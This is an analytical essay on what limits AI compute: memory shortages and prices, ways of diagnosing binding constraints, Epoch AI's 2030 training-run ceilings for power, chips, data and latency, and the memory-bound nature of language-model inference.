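All the estimates of the memory shortage below come from an early 2026 interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and had argued since 2024 that AI would need far more memory, so he has some interest in being right.

Memory manufacturers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for three to four years. Meanwhile, AI models began to reason at greater length, which requires more memory while they run. It took about a year for this demand to raise prices, and another three to six months for manufacturers to start building. A factory takes two years to build, so Patel expects no meaningful new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. For 2026 and 2027, he considers clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machinery, to be the main limit on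 making more chips. (He expects lithography machines to take over that role later in the decade.)

Rodrik's rule for such cases is that "a constant cannot explain a change." Limited factory space cannot fully explain the shortage, because space had already been limited for years, while demand had changed.

Prices are the clearest evidence of which constraint binds. Ordinary memory rose from $3–4 per gigabyte to about $12, which raised the cost of the memory in an iPhone from roughly $50 to $150. Not all buyers paid the new price immediately. Apple, for example, buys on contracts that last three months to a year, so its costs lag behind the market.

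Memory also takes up about 30 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, or $180 billion out of $600 billion. This share depends partly on how one divides Nvidia's profit margin between the memory and logic in its products. It is also a poor measure of how much more memory the companies are buying. If the price of memory had tripled while the amount they bought and all other costs stayed the same, the share would have risen from 12.5 percent to 30 percent.

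High prices show that memory is scarce, but the first test requires comparing it with other inputs. Santos and Hani (2021) stress in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that an input binds only if it is scarcer than the inputs it must be used with. If chip packaging or grid connections were even scarcer, more memory would add little to AI capacity, however expensive memory was.

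The second test is harder to apply because memory supply has not yet changed enough for anyone to observe the effect. The phone market may provide a large enough change. Patel projects that smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, mostly because cheap phones disappear, and expects the memory this frees to go to AI. If each missing phone would have contained 4 gigabytes, that is 1.2 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs three to four times the silicon area for the same amount of data, so the same silicon would make 300 to 400 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for roughly 4 to 5 million chips with the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H100. If memory binds and manufacturers can convert the production, AI companies should be able to install several million more chips with that much memory. If the memory becomes available but installations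 do not rise, something else probably binds.

Companies are trying to get round the shortage in many ways. AI companies sign longer contracts than phone makers and pay higher margins. Micron, a memory manufacturer, bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chip, and its competitors SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to fit more production into their existing plants. Elon Musk has announced a plan for a factory that would process a million silicon wafers a month.

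Another workaround would be to redesign AI systems to use ordinary memory, but Patel considers it unattractive. In the same space along the edge of a chip, a stack of HBM delivers about 2,500 gigabytes a second, while ordinary memory delivers 64 to 128. With ordinary memory, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle much of the time for lack of data.

Developers already have a simpler way to get more from their hardware, which is to run models more slowly, but they do not use it. Patel thinks that Anthropic could run its Opus 4.6 model at about half speed and charge a quarter or a fifth of the price, because each chip would produce far more tokens. Customers, however, prefer speed. Running the model fast makes sense if the company is trying to maximise revenue, but it would be a puzzling choice for a company short of compute if it wanted to maximise the number of tokens.

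The fourth test gives a clear result for phones: as expected, products that depend less on memory are less affected. Patel's analysts report that the Chinese manufacturers Xiaomi and Oppo are halving their production of cheap and mid-range models. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of these phones, their margins are thinner, and their makers usually have no long-term contracts. Memory and storage add about $150 to the cost of a $1,000 iPhone, but Apple can absorb some of the increase and its customers can afford the rest.

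AI chips do not fit this pattern. Memory, the scarce input, accounts for about half of their cost, yet their sales are growing rapidly because their buyers can outbid everyone else. The fourth test works when all users face the same scarcity, but not when one group can take the scarce input from the others. A better test would be whether AI companies whose work needs less memory are expanding faster than other AI companies.

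The evidence that memory limits production is therefore strong for phones and weaker for AI. The prices and the manufacturers' behaviour are consistent with Lightcap's claim that memory had replaced power as the bottleneck. But they don't show how much AI capacity an extra batch of memory would have added in 2026, or how soon the next constraint would have stopped further growth.

### Rents, orders, idle machines and statements

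Analysts also look at the rental price of AI chips. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years. It rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Newer chips do several times as much work, and he calculates that an H100 would rent for about $1 in 2026 if they were plentiful. Instead, some AI developers have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. This is good evidence that computing power is scarce, but rising rents don't show which input is scarce, because a shortage of memory, power or logic chips would raise them in the same way. Better models also make an hour on an old chip more valuable, since it can produce more useful output.

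Long contracts make rents harder to interpret. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has more than 98 percent of its capacity on contracts longer than three years. Suppose 90 percent of the market pays an old contract price of $2 and 10 percent pays a new price of $2.40. The average price has risen only 2 percent, to $2.04, while the price of an additional chip has risen 20 percent. New contracts therefore show a shortage that the average hides, but they overstate what most companies are paying.

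Orders and delivery times can exaggerate a shortage because buyers who expect to wait may order the same thing from several suppliers. If two developers each need 1,000 chips and order that many from each of three suppliers, the order books show 6,000 chips. If the suppliers together deliver 500 a month, the wait appears to be a year, although four months of production would meet the real need. After those four months, the developers cancel their orders for the other 4,000 chips, and the shortage seems to end suddenly.

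A long delivery time can also be normal. A chip factory takes two years to build even when nobody is short of chips. Spending plans can also suggest a shortage that doesn't exist, because much of this year's money pays for later years. Google's 2026 plan includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Those deposits reflect what Google expects to need by then and don't show that it lacks power today.

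Idle equipment seems to be more direct evidence, since an input with slack does not bind. But one has to know exactly what is idle and when. Patel lists four limits on an AI chip: its arithmetic, its connection to other chips, the speed of its memory and the amount of memory. A chip can have half its memory empty while it waits for data from the other half. An engineer who measured only how full the memory was would miss that faster memory would increase output. Companies may also keep machines in reserve for busy hours, so machines that are idle at night may all be in use during the day.

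High prices and idle equipment can occur together. Santos and Hani describe a similar combination in labour markets, where graduates earn high wages but many are unemployed. They suggest that the unemployed may lack the right skills or that something prevents firms from reaching them. Chips may also sit idle during a shortage, because they are too old for the job or because the building has no power yet. In either case, adding more chips of the same kind in the same place would not help.

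Executives know things about their companies that outsiders cannot measure, but they also have reasons to announce a shortage. A memory manufacturer that predicts a shortage lasting several years gives customers a reason to sign long contracts at high prices. A developer that says it has too little compute suggests to investors that demand for its product is strong. Anthropic described itself as compute-constrained in a share filing, where an impression of strong demand is particularly useful.

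An honest statement about a shortage can still leave out its cause. According to Patel, Anthropic signed fewer contracts than it could have because it did not want to risk bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Revenue grew faster, and the company ran short of compute. Compute may well have been the binding constraint by then, but a year earlier it was Anthropic's willingness to take financial risks. Patel says that for about four months suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI because they doubted that it could pay, so its constraint was money until it raised more.

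Costly actions are better evidence than statements. Anthropic bought short-term compute at the cost of an operating loss, and this is stronger evidence than its share filing that it expected to gain from more compute.

### Three common mistakes

The most expensive input is not necessarily the binding one. Patel puts the annual rent for a gigawatt of AI computing capacity at about $10 billion. If a data centre of that size lacks transformers worth $50 million, each month of delay costs more than $800 million in lost rent. The chips cost far more than the transformers, but extra chips would be useless until the transformers arrive. An input can be a company's largest expense without being a bottleneck if the company can buy as much of it as it wants.

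High profits don't prove that there is a bottleneck either. An interactive calculator for a course at Stanford attributes Nvidia's extraordinary margins to a bottleneck in chips. Scarcity can raise profits, but so can a lack of competitors, and profits can stay high after the bottleneck eases. Patel expects energy suppliers to keep earning good margins after energy stops being the main limit on AI.

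Contracts can also send the profit from scarcity to someone other than the seller. Suppose two companies each own an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour. One rents it out at an old contract price of $2 an hour, and the other gets $2.40. The first has a gross margin of 30 percent and the second 42 percent. The first company's customer saves the 40 cents an hour. If that customer is an AI developer, its profits might look like evidence of a bottleneck in AI models.

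Low profits can also precede a shortage. Memory manufacturers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories as a result, which helped cause the shortage that followed. Someone judging by profits that year would probably have thought memory was no problem.

The third mistake is to pick the input whose supply grows most slowly. The Stanford calculator assumes that chip production grows by 45 percent a year, network speed by 35 percent, memory bandwidth by 28 percent and energy capacity by 15 percent. It then labels energy, the slowest, "binding" and puts the growth of usable computing power at 15 percent. Stanford presents the calculator as a teaching toy and warns that the inputs depend on one another. The more basic problem is that it applies Liebig's law of the minimum, which is about amounts, to growth rates.

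Suppose a developer starts with enough power for twice as many chips as it has, and chips and power then grow at the calculator's rates. The table shows both by how much computing they can support.

| Year | Chips | Power | Usable computing | Growth over the year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 1.45 | 2.30 | 1.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 45% |
| 3 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 45% |
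| 4 | 4.42 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 15% |

Chips are the binding constraint for almost three years, even though their supply grows three times as fast as that of power. More power during that time would not increase computing. Growth in computing drops to 15 percent only when the spare power is used up. A forecaster who used the calculator's rule from the start would expect computing to reach 1.52 by the end of the third year, half the actual amount.

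If S is the initial supply of power divided by the amount the chips need, power starts to bind after

ln(S) / ln(1.45/1.15) years

Power becomes the binding constraint in about five months if the supply is 10 percent more than the chips need, and in six years if it is four times what they need. The growth rates show which way the constraint is moving, but predicting when it will bind also requires a figure for the slack.

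The rates must also be comparable. The calculator's figure for chips is the growth in total arithmetic capacity produced each year, while its figure for memory is the improvement in bandwidth from one generation of chips to the next, which leaves out growth in the number of chips. The energy rate also needs adjusting, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. If that efficiency improved by 20 percent a year, 15 percent more power would support 38 percent more computing. The developer in the table, which starts with twice the power it needs, would then run short after about 14 years instead of three.

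## What limits the size of a training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) looks at the training of a single model. Unlike the Stanford calculator, it estimates slack as well as growth. It is the fullest analysis of this kind, but it is a forecast based on what was known in the summer of 2024.

In 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. To assess whether such a run would be possible, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own. The smallest of these estimates is the limit, as in the formula for fixed proportions.

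| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power, one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 | 30 |
| Power, several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 | 100 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 | 50 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,300 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 33 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible. It expected power to bind first and chip production second.

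### Power

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts (MW) for the cluster. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. If nothing else changed, it would need 136 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations in 2023.

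Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this figure. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030 if their efficiency kept improving by 28 percent a year. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the work per watt again. Runs would also last three times as long, about 216 days instead of 72, and so spread the same energy over more time. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

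5,000 / 24 ≈ 200, and 200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW

The result depends heavily on duration. If runs still took 72 days, the same calculation would give 17 GW.

A single campus would struggle to supply even 6 GW. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, though two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus of up to 5 GW. The data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, together had about 5 GW. Epoch AI therefore estimated 1 to 5 GW for one campus. With 5 GW, a developer could complete a run of 2e29 FLOP in just over 300 days.

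For training across several sites, the estimate starts from the capacity of all American data centres, about 40 GW in 2024. At 15 percent growth a year, this would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Other kinds of computing would need about 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The company with the most chips might have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share for one run, which would give the run about 8 GW.

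The 30 GW figure is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to both. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year, only about 11 GW would remain for AI, compared with about 59 GW at 20 percent. This helps explain why the final range is as wide as 2 to 45 GW.

The estimate also assumes that supply will not grow beyond what utilities and analysts already forecast. Money would probably not prevent a larger expansion, since Epoch AI put the cost of power for a 2030 run at about 40 percent of the cost of the chips. The United States has also expanded supply on a large scale before, adding 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. Delays are a greater obstacle. Transmission lines take about ten years, new power stations had recently waited five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. The limit on power in 2030 therefore depends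 partly on how early developers place their orders.

### Training across several sites

Distant sites can train one model together because each can hold a copy of it. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model's numerical parameters after each batch. Each site can process its own part of a batch and exchange results with the others only once per update.

Epoch AI checked whether the distance between data centres would slow training too much by imagining an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop through the main American data-centre regions. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange requires two circuits, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. Batches of 60 million tokens would allow a run of 6e31 FLOP, far above the power ceiling.

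Bandwidth is a tighter limit. If a single fast network switch from 2024 carried the traffic, exchanging updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds. The largest possible run would then be 3e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the best-supplied single campus could support. Extra fibre is cheap compared with the chips it connects, and Epoch AI expected developers to use many switches in parallel and replace them with faster ones, which would raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

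The study's model treats these limits differently from the four main ceilings. A run across several sites needs both power and bandwidth, so the model uses the smaller of those two limits. But a developer can choose between several sites and one campus, so the model uses whichever option allows the larger run. Extra bandwidth therefore raises the ceiling only when bandwidth is the smaller limit and several sites allow a larger run than one campus.

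Training across sites has less support in practice than in theory. Google trained models including Gemini Ultra across several data centres, but did not make clear how far apart they were. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports that developers have synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, but sites this close may well depend on the same regional power supply. The estimate of up to 45 GW assumes that a developer can use data centres across the whole country.

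Epoch AI notes in *AI in 2030* that developers can generate synthetic data at several sites because this work is mostly inference. As more training relies on such data, the power available at any one site should limit training runs less.

### Chips and data

Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. The main limits on growth would be packaging, which joins logic and memory into one unit, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, which was already nearly sold out until 2026. Silicon wafers were much less scarce. The two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

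Chips remain in use for years, so the study adds up production over time, assuming that each year's new chips are 44 percent faster than the previous year's. It also assumes that one developer has 10 to 40 percent of the stock and uses most of that share for training. In the median case, a single run has the equivalent of 100 million H100s. These would complete 9e29 FLOP in about 130 days at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit rate.

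The data ceiling relies on the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a given amount of compute goes furthest when a model has about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token. If there are D tokens, the best model has D/20 parameters, and the training compute is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

The indexed web contains roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, which would support a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Epoch AI also counted images and video, but no one knows how many text tokens an image is equivalent to, and its estimates ranged from 2 to 290. After adjusting for quality and repeated use, it estimated a total of 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. The compute estimate scales with the square of the number of tokens, so this fiftyfold range in data becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute.

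Developers could get past this ceiling by training a larger model on the same data, which would still improve the model, though less efficiently, or by generating more data. Epoch AI estimated that generating data might double the compute needed to train a model, but left synthetic data out of the range because the evidence was mixed. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could lower the ceiling because they might use up the available data with a tenth of the compute or less.

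### The latency wall

More chips shorten a training run only if they can work at the same time, but some steps have to happen in sequence. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. The model must also finish updating its parameters after one batch before it starts the next. Each step takes a minimum time regardless of how many chips share the work, so a run must last at least

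T = t × L × D/B

Here t is the minimum time per layer and batch, L the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch.

Epoch AI calculated t from the time taken by one matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a model. Within a single server, this is at least 13.7 microseconds: 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for the chips to share their results. Each layer has four such multiplications in sequence, and training passes through it twice, once forward and once backward. The eight multiplications therefore take about 110 microseconds, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120.

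Suppose a run may last nine months and each batch has 60 million tokens, which was rumoured to be GPT-4's batch size. The largest model that can be trained in that time has about 670 trillion parameters and 890 layers. Each batch takes at least 120 microseconds per layer, or 0.107 seconds in total. The Chinchilla rule requires 13.4 quadrillion tokens, or 223 million batches, which take about nine months at that speed. The run would use around 5e31 FLOP.

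A run this large would require many servers to work together on every layer, and signals take longer to travel between servers than within one. Epoch AI estimated that each layer would take at least 400 microseconds per batch on a cluster of 300 million H100s, which lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP.

Larger batches would allow larger training runs, but only up to the critical batch size. In the single-server version of the calculation, doubling the batch size roughly triples the largest possible run.

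Each batch provides an estimate of how the parameters should change. The estimate from a small batch is noisy, and doubling the batch makes an update worth almost two of the old ones. A run then needs about half as many updates and no more data. Once the estimate is precise, a larger batch adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the improvement from one update:

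improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

Doubling the batch size raises the improvement per update by 83 percent at a tenth of the critical batch size, 33 percent at the critical size, and 5 percent at ten times the critical size. Beyond the critical size, a developer therefore uses much more compute to save a little time.

Where the latency wall falls depends on whether the critical batch size grows with the size of the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that better models can use larger batches because detecting their remaining errors takes more examples. On this basis, Epoch AI assumed that the usable batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count, but called the assumption speculative.

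More recent experiments link the critical batch size to the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that it rises as a power of the number of training tokens, D, and cites an earlier fit of 22.91 × D^0.47 in which the number of parameters made little difference. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also reports earlier findings that the critical batch size grows mostly because of additional data. Data and parameters grow together under the Chinchilla rule, so the important difference is the exponent, which is 0.47 instead of about 0.33. At 13.4 quadrillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 870 million tokens, 14 times the size assumed above, which would push the wall far beyond the range in the study. But the fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so this is an enormous extrapolation.

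*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) gives some reason for caution about the formula. It measured the critical batch size directly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that it rises quickly early in training and then levels off. This does not necessarily conflict with the formula, because the study followed individual runs, whereas the formula compares runs with different amounts of data. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rose, the researchers also trained the smaller model with 43 percent fewer updates and slightly better results.

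A related problem may arise long before the latency wall. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications with 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To keep it busy, a developer must give it large blocks of work in which it uses each number many times. Spreading a run over more chips makes the blocks smaller, so the chips spend more time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that this starts to noticeably reduce chip utilization in three-month runs of about 1e28 FLOP, a twentieth of the size projected for 2030. Faster connections that already exist could raise this threshold to about 1e30 FLOP.

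Epoch AI mentions this problem in a note but does not give it a ceiling of its own. The problem would lower the ceilings set by chips and power rather than stop a run abruptly. If chips spent twice as much of their time waiting, a developer would need more chips and more power for the same run.

### How likely power is to bind first

The study's ranges are 80 percent intervals, with a 10 percent chance that the value falls below the range and the same chance that it falls above. The ranges for chips and for power across several sites overlap from 1e29 to 2e30, so it is uncertain which constraint binds first.

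We can estimate the probability that chips bind first by assuming that the two ceilings are independent and lognormally distributed (their logarithms are normally distributed). The study gives a median of 9e29 for chips but none for power across several sites. The midpoint of the power range on a logarithmic scale is 2e29.

An 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median. Measured in powers of ten, the standard deviations are 0.78 for power and 0.66 for chips, and the medians are 0.65 apart. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.78² + 0.66²) = 1.02. Chips bind first if the difference falls at least 0.65/1.02 = 0.64 standard deviations below its mean, which has a 26 percent probability.

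The assumption of independence is a simplification. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, because heavy investment in one would probably come with investment in the other. If the ceilings themselves had that correlation, the probability that chips bind first would fall from 26 to 19 percent. The median for power could also be higher. The study's central estimate of 8 GW corresponds to about 2.7e29 FLOP, and using that as the median would raise the probability from 26 to 30 percent.

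Data makes the ranking even less certain. If its ceiling is also lognormal and independent, with a median at the middle of its range, power is the lowest of the three 62 percent of the time, chips 20 percent and data 18 percent. The data ceiling is usually far above the others, but its range is so wide that it often falls below them. (This probably overstates the risk, because the range leaves out synthetic data.)

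Uncertainty also lowers the run size a forecaster should expect. Suppose power and chips each allow either 1 or 3 units of training, with equal probability and independently. Each allows 2 units on average, but a run can reach 3 units only if both allow it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average run is therefore 1.5 units.

The same thing happens with the lognormal ceilings. Their means are about 1.0e30 for power and 2.9e30 for chips, but the mean of the lower of the two is only 3.8e29. A few very high values can distort a mean, but the medians follow the same pattern, falling from 2e29 for power alone to 1.5e29 for the lower of power and chips, and to 1.1e29 when data is included.

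A run of 2e29 FLOP is possible only if the ceilings for power, chips and data are all at least that high. Under the same assumptions, the probability is 50 percent for power, 84 percent for chips and 82 percent for data, which gives a 34 percent chance that all three are high enough. This is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that such a run was likely to be feasible. Correlated ceilings and a higher median for power would narrow the gap, and the study's simulation also lets developers choose a single campus when that allows a larger run. Still, a forecaster who takes the middle of the lowest range as the most likely limit will be too optimistic.

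Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated. Its ranking therefore depended on developers not building much more power capacity than utilities expected. Memory, which Lightcap named as the bottleneck in 2026, is part of the limit on chip production.

### Revisions in 2025

EPRI and Epoch AI approached power from the other direction in August 2025. They asked how much power the largest runs would need if existing trends continued:

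growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows fourfold a year while runs become 26 percent longer and chips 40 percent more efficient, the power needed grows by a factor of 4/(1.26 × 1.40) = 2.27 a year, close to the historical rate of 2.2.

They expected duration to grow more slowly, by 10 to 20 percent a year. Many runs already took over 100 days, and a developer that trains for too long risks being overtaken by rivals with newer methods. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, duration 10 percent and efficiency 33 percent, power demand would grow 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI summarised the results as annual growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold, and based its estimate of 4 to 16 GW for 2030 on that range. The formula does not capture the possibility that, if runs cannot get longer, developers will accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger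 clusters.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects a training run of about 1e29 FLOP and 10 GW. That is half the compute and considerably more power than the estimate a year earlier of 2e29 FLOP and 6 GW. Most of the difference is due to the length of the run. *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading training runs had settled at around two months. Repeating the earlier calculation for 1e29 FLOP, with runs that stay at 72 days, gives about 9 GW.

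The range of 4 to 16 GW describes how much power developers would want, while the earlier range of 2 to 45 GW describes how much they could get, so the narrower range does not mean that the power ceiling has become more certain. Epoch AI says it did not model supply limits in detail for the newer range and is not certain that so much growth is feasible. If the older range is treated as lognormal, there is about a three-in-four chance that supply is at least 4 GW, but only a one-in-three chance that it is at least 16 GW.

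The outlook for total power supply improved. EPRI estimated that AI data centres in the United States could have more than 50 GW by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 study. If one run could still use 26 percent of the total, it could draw 13 GW instead of 8. Epoch AI still expected that human-written public text might run out before 2030, but did not expect this to stop the growth of training.

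The largest clusters grew quickly between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. For Grok 3, released in February 2025, xAI used at least 100,000 H100s in a data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. EPRI puts Grok 3's training compute at about 4e26 FLOP, 20 times that of GPT-4. By August 2025, xAI had doubled the number of chips at the site to 200,000.

OpenAI also planned a 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 2026. Each chip can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit rate, the 400,000 chips could complete a run of about 6e27 FLOP in 100 days. That is 16 times the compute of Grok 3, enough to keep up with growth of 4.2-fold a year until early 2027.

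This figure shows what the planned machines could do if OpenAI used them all for one run. Neither of the 2025 studies estimates the training compute, cluster size or number of sites for any model released in 2026.

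## What limits the running of a trained model

A training run is one job that lasts for months, whereas a finished model handles a huge number of separate requests from users who each expect an answer within seconds or minutes. The same chips can do both kinds of work, but running a model often leaves most of their arithmetic units idle because data doesn't arrive from memory fast enough.

### How a language model answers

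A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token in the prompt and the answer, the model stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. To write each new token, the chips must read the model's weights (its parameters) and the conversation's entire KV cache.

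Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic often limits prefill, while memory limits decode. In prefill, a chip reads a weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt, but in decode for a single user, it applies the weight to only one token per read. Prefill therefore has a much higher arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a chip performs per byte it reads.

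### The roofline model

Engineers use arithmetic intensity to work out how fast a chip can run. *RooflineBench* (2026) states the standard formula, called the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

This is the formula for fixed proportions again, with arithmetic and data as the two inputs. Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays constant. It reaches the peak when intensity equals the peak speed divided by the bandwidth.

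Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second and its peak speed with 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. According to a footnote in the data sheet, the peak is "with sparsity", meaning it relies on a feature that skips some of the zeros in a model. Without that feature, the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion FLOP/s. To reach it, an H100 must perform 989/3.35, or about 295, operations for each byte it reads from memory.

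A model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit form takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the model needs two chips, which together can read 6,700 gigabytes a second. Reading all the weights for each token takes 140/6,700 seconds, or 21 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 48 tokens a second. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations. At 48 tokens a second, that is 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3 percent of what the two chips can do.

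Increasing memory bandwidth by 10 percent would speed up this answer by 10 percent, but faster arithmetic would not speed it up at all. The example has an intensity of one operation per byte, which is within the range of roughly one to two that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives for decode with a single user. The mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips with 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

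### Serving many users at once

A developer can use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving several users in a batch. The chips read each weight once and apply it to one token for each user, so a batch of 60 users raises the intensity to 60 operations per byte. If the chips had to read only weights, a batch of 295 users would use all of their arithmetic capacity.

However, each user also needs a KV cache. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of about this size, has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 328 kilobytes per token. The weights leave 20 of the two chips' 160 gigabytes free, which is enough for 61,000 tokens. The chips can hold 61 conversations of 1,000 tokens, 6 of 10,000, or one of 61,000.

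With 61 short conversations running at once, the two chips can generate about 2,550 tokens a second in total, 53 times as many as for one user, while each user's speed falls only from 48 tokens a second to 42. The chips still use just 18 percent of their arithmetic capacity. Memory capacity is now the binding constraint, because there is no room for a 62nd conversation.

Two more chips would help far more than one might expect. If the developer used them as a separate pair, they would hold a second copy of the weights, and total output would merely double. If all four chips share one copy, they have 180 gigabytes free and can serve 549 users at the same speed as before. Output rises ninefold to 23,000 tokens a second, and the chips use 83 percent of their arithmetic. (These are upper limits, since real chips fall short of their peak bandwidth and lose time exchanging data.)

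Longer conversations make bandwidth scarce again. Users share the weights but not their caches, so a larger batch does not increase the number of operations per byte of cache, which is about 8 for Llama 3 70B. When conversations average more than about 1,500 tokens, no number of users can raise the overall intensity to 295 operations per byte, even with unlimited memory capacity. At that length, each new token takes about 144 billion operations and requires reading 0.49 gigabytes from the user's cache alone.

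Model designers have already reduced this problem by letting attention heads (the parts of a model that look up earlier tokens) share keys and values. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) compares three models in batches of up to 64 and finds that larger batches raise arithmetic intensity but also require more memory. Memory use grows fastest in the older type of model, in which each head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, eight heads share one set. Without sharing, its cache would be eight times as large, and the two chips would have room for 7 short conversations instead of 61.

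### Which of four limits binds

*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of maximum decode speed, models the same four limits that Patel lists for an AI chip: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the connection between chips.

The connection between chips matters because those sharing a model must combine their results, typically twice in every layer. If each exchange takes 9.2 microseconds, the figure used earlier for chips in one server, 80 layers add 1.5 milliseconds per token. Two chips need 21 milliseconds to read the weights, so the added time is minor. Eight chips need only 5.2 milliseconds, so the exchanges take up more than a fifth of the total time. Going from two chips to eight therefore makes a single answer 3.3 times as fast instead of four times. Adding more chips could not raise the speed above about 680 tokens a second.

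These messages are small, so Ma and Patterson argue that the delay in sending them matters more than network bandwidth. Too little memory capacity makes the delays worse because developers have to spread a model over more chips. *FLINT* (2026) measures this effect by comparing the smallest system that can hold a model with a hypothetical one that fits in a single chip package. Chips spend some of their time waiting for one another, and the paper attributes most of this waiting to an uneven division of work. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts, so chips that hold popular experts have more work and finish late.

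Which limit binds depends on the task. In prefill it is usually arithmetic. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 140 trillion operations, which take two H100s 71 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. Developers of prefill chips can therefore save money by using slower memory. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with 40 percent less memory bandwidth and found that prefill took only 17 percent longer. It would have taken 67 percent longer if bandwidth had been the limit throughout, so bandwidth seems to be the limit for about a quarter of prefill time.

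That share may be growing. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decode in Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models, needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, but that sparser models are making prefill more dependent on memory. If each token uses one expert in 32, a prompt must be about 32 times as long to give every expert the same amount of work, so the H100 would need 9,400 tokens instead of 295 to stay busy. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes both phases as limited by memory, perhaps because its example model has a trillion parameters and models of that size are usually sparse.

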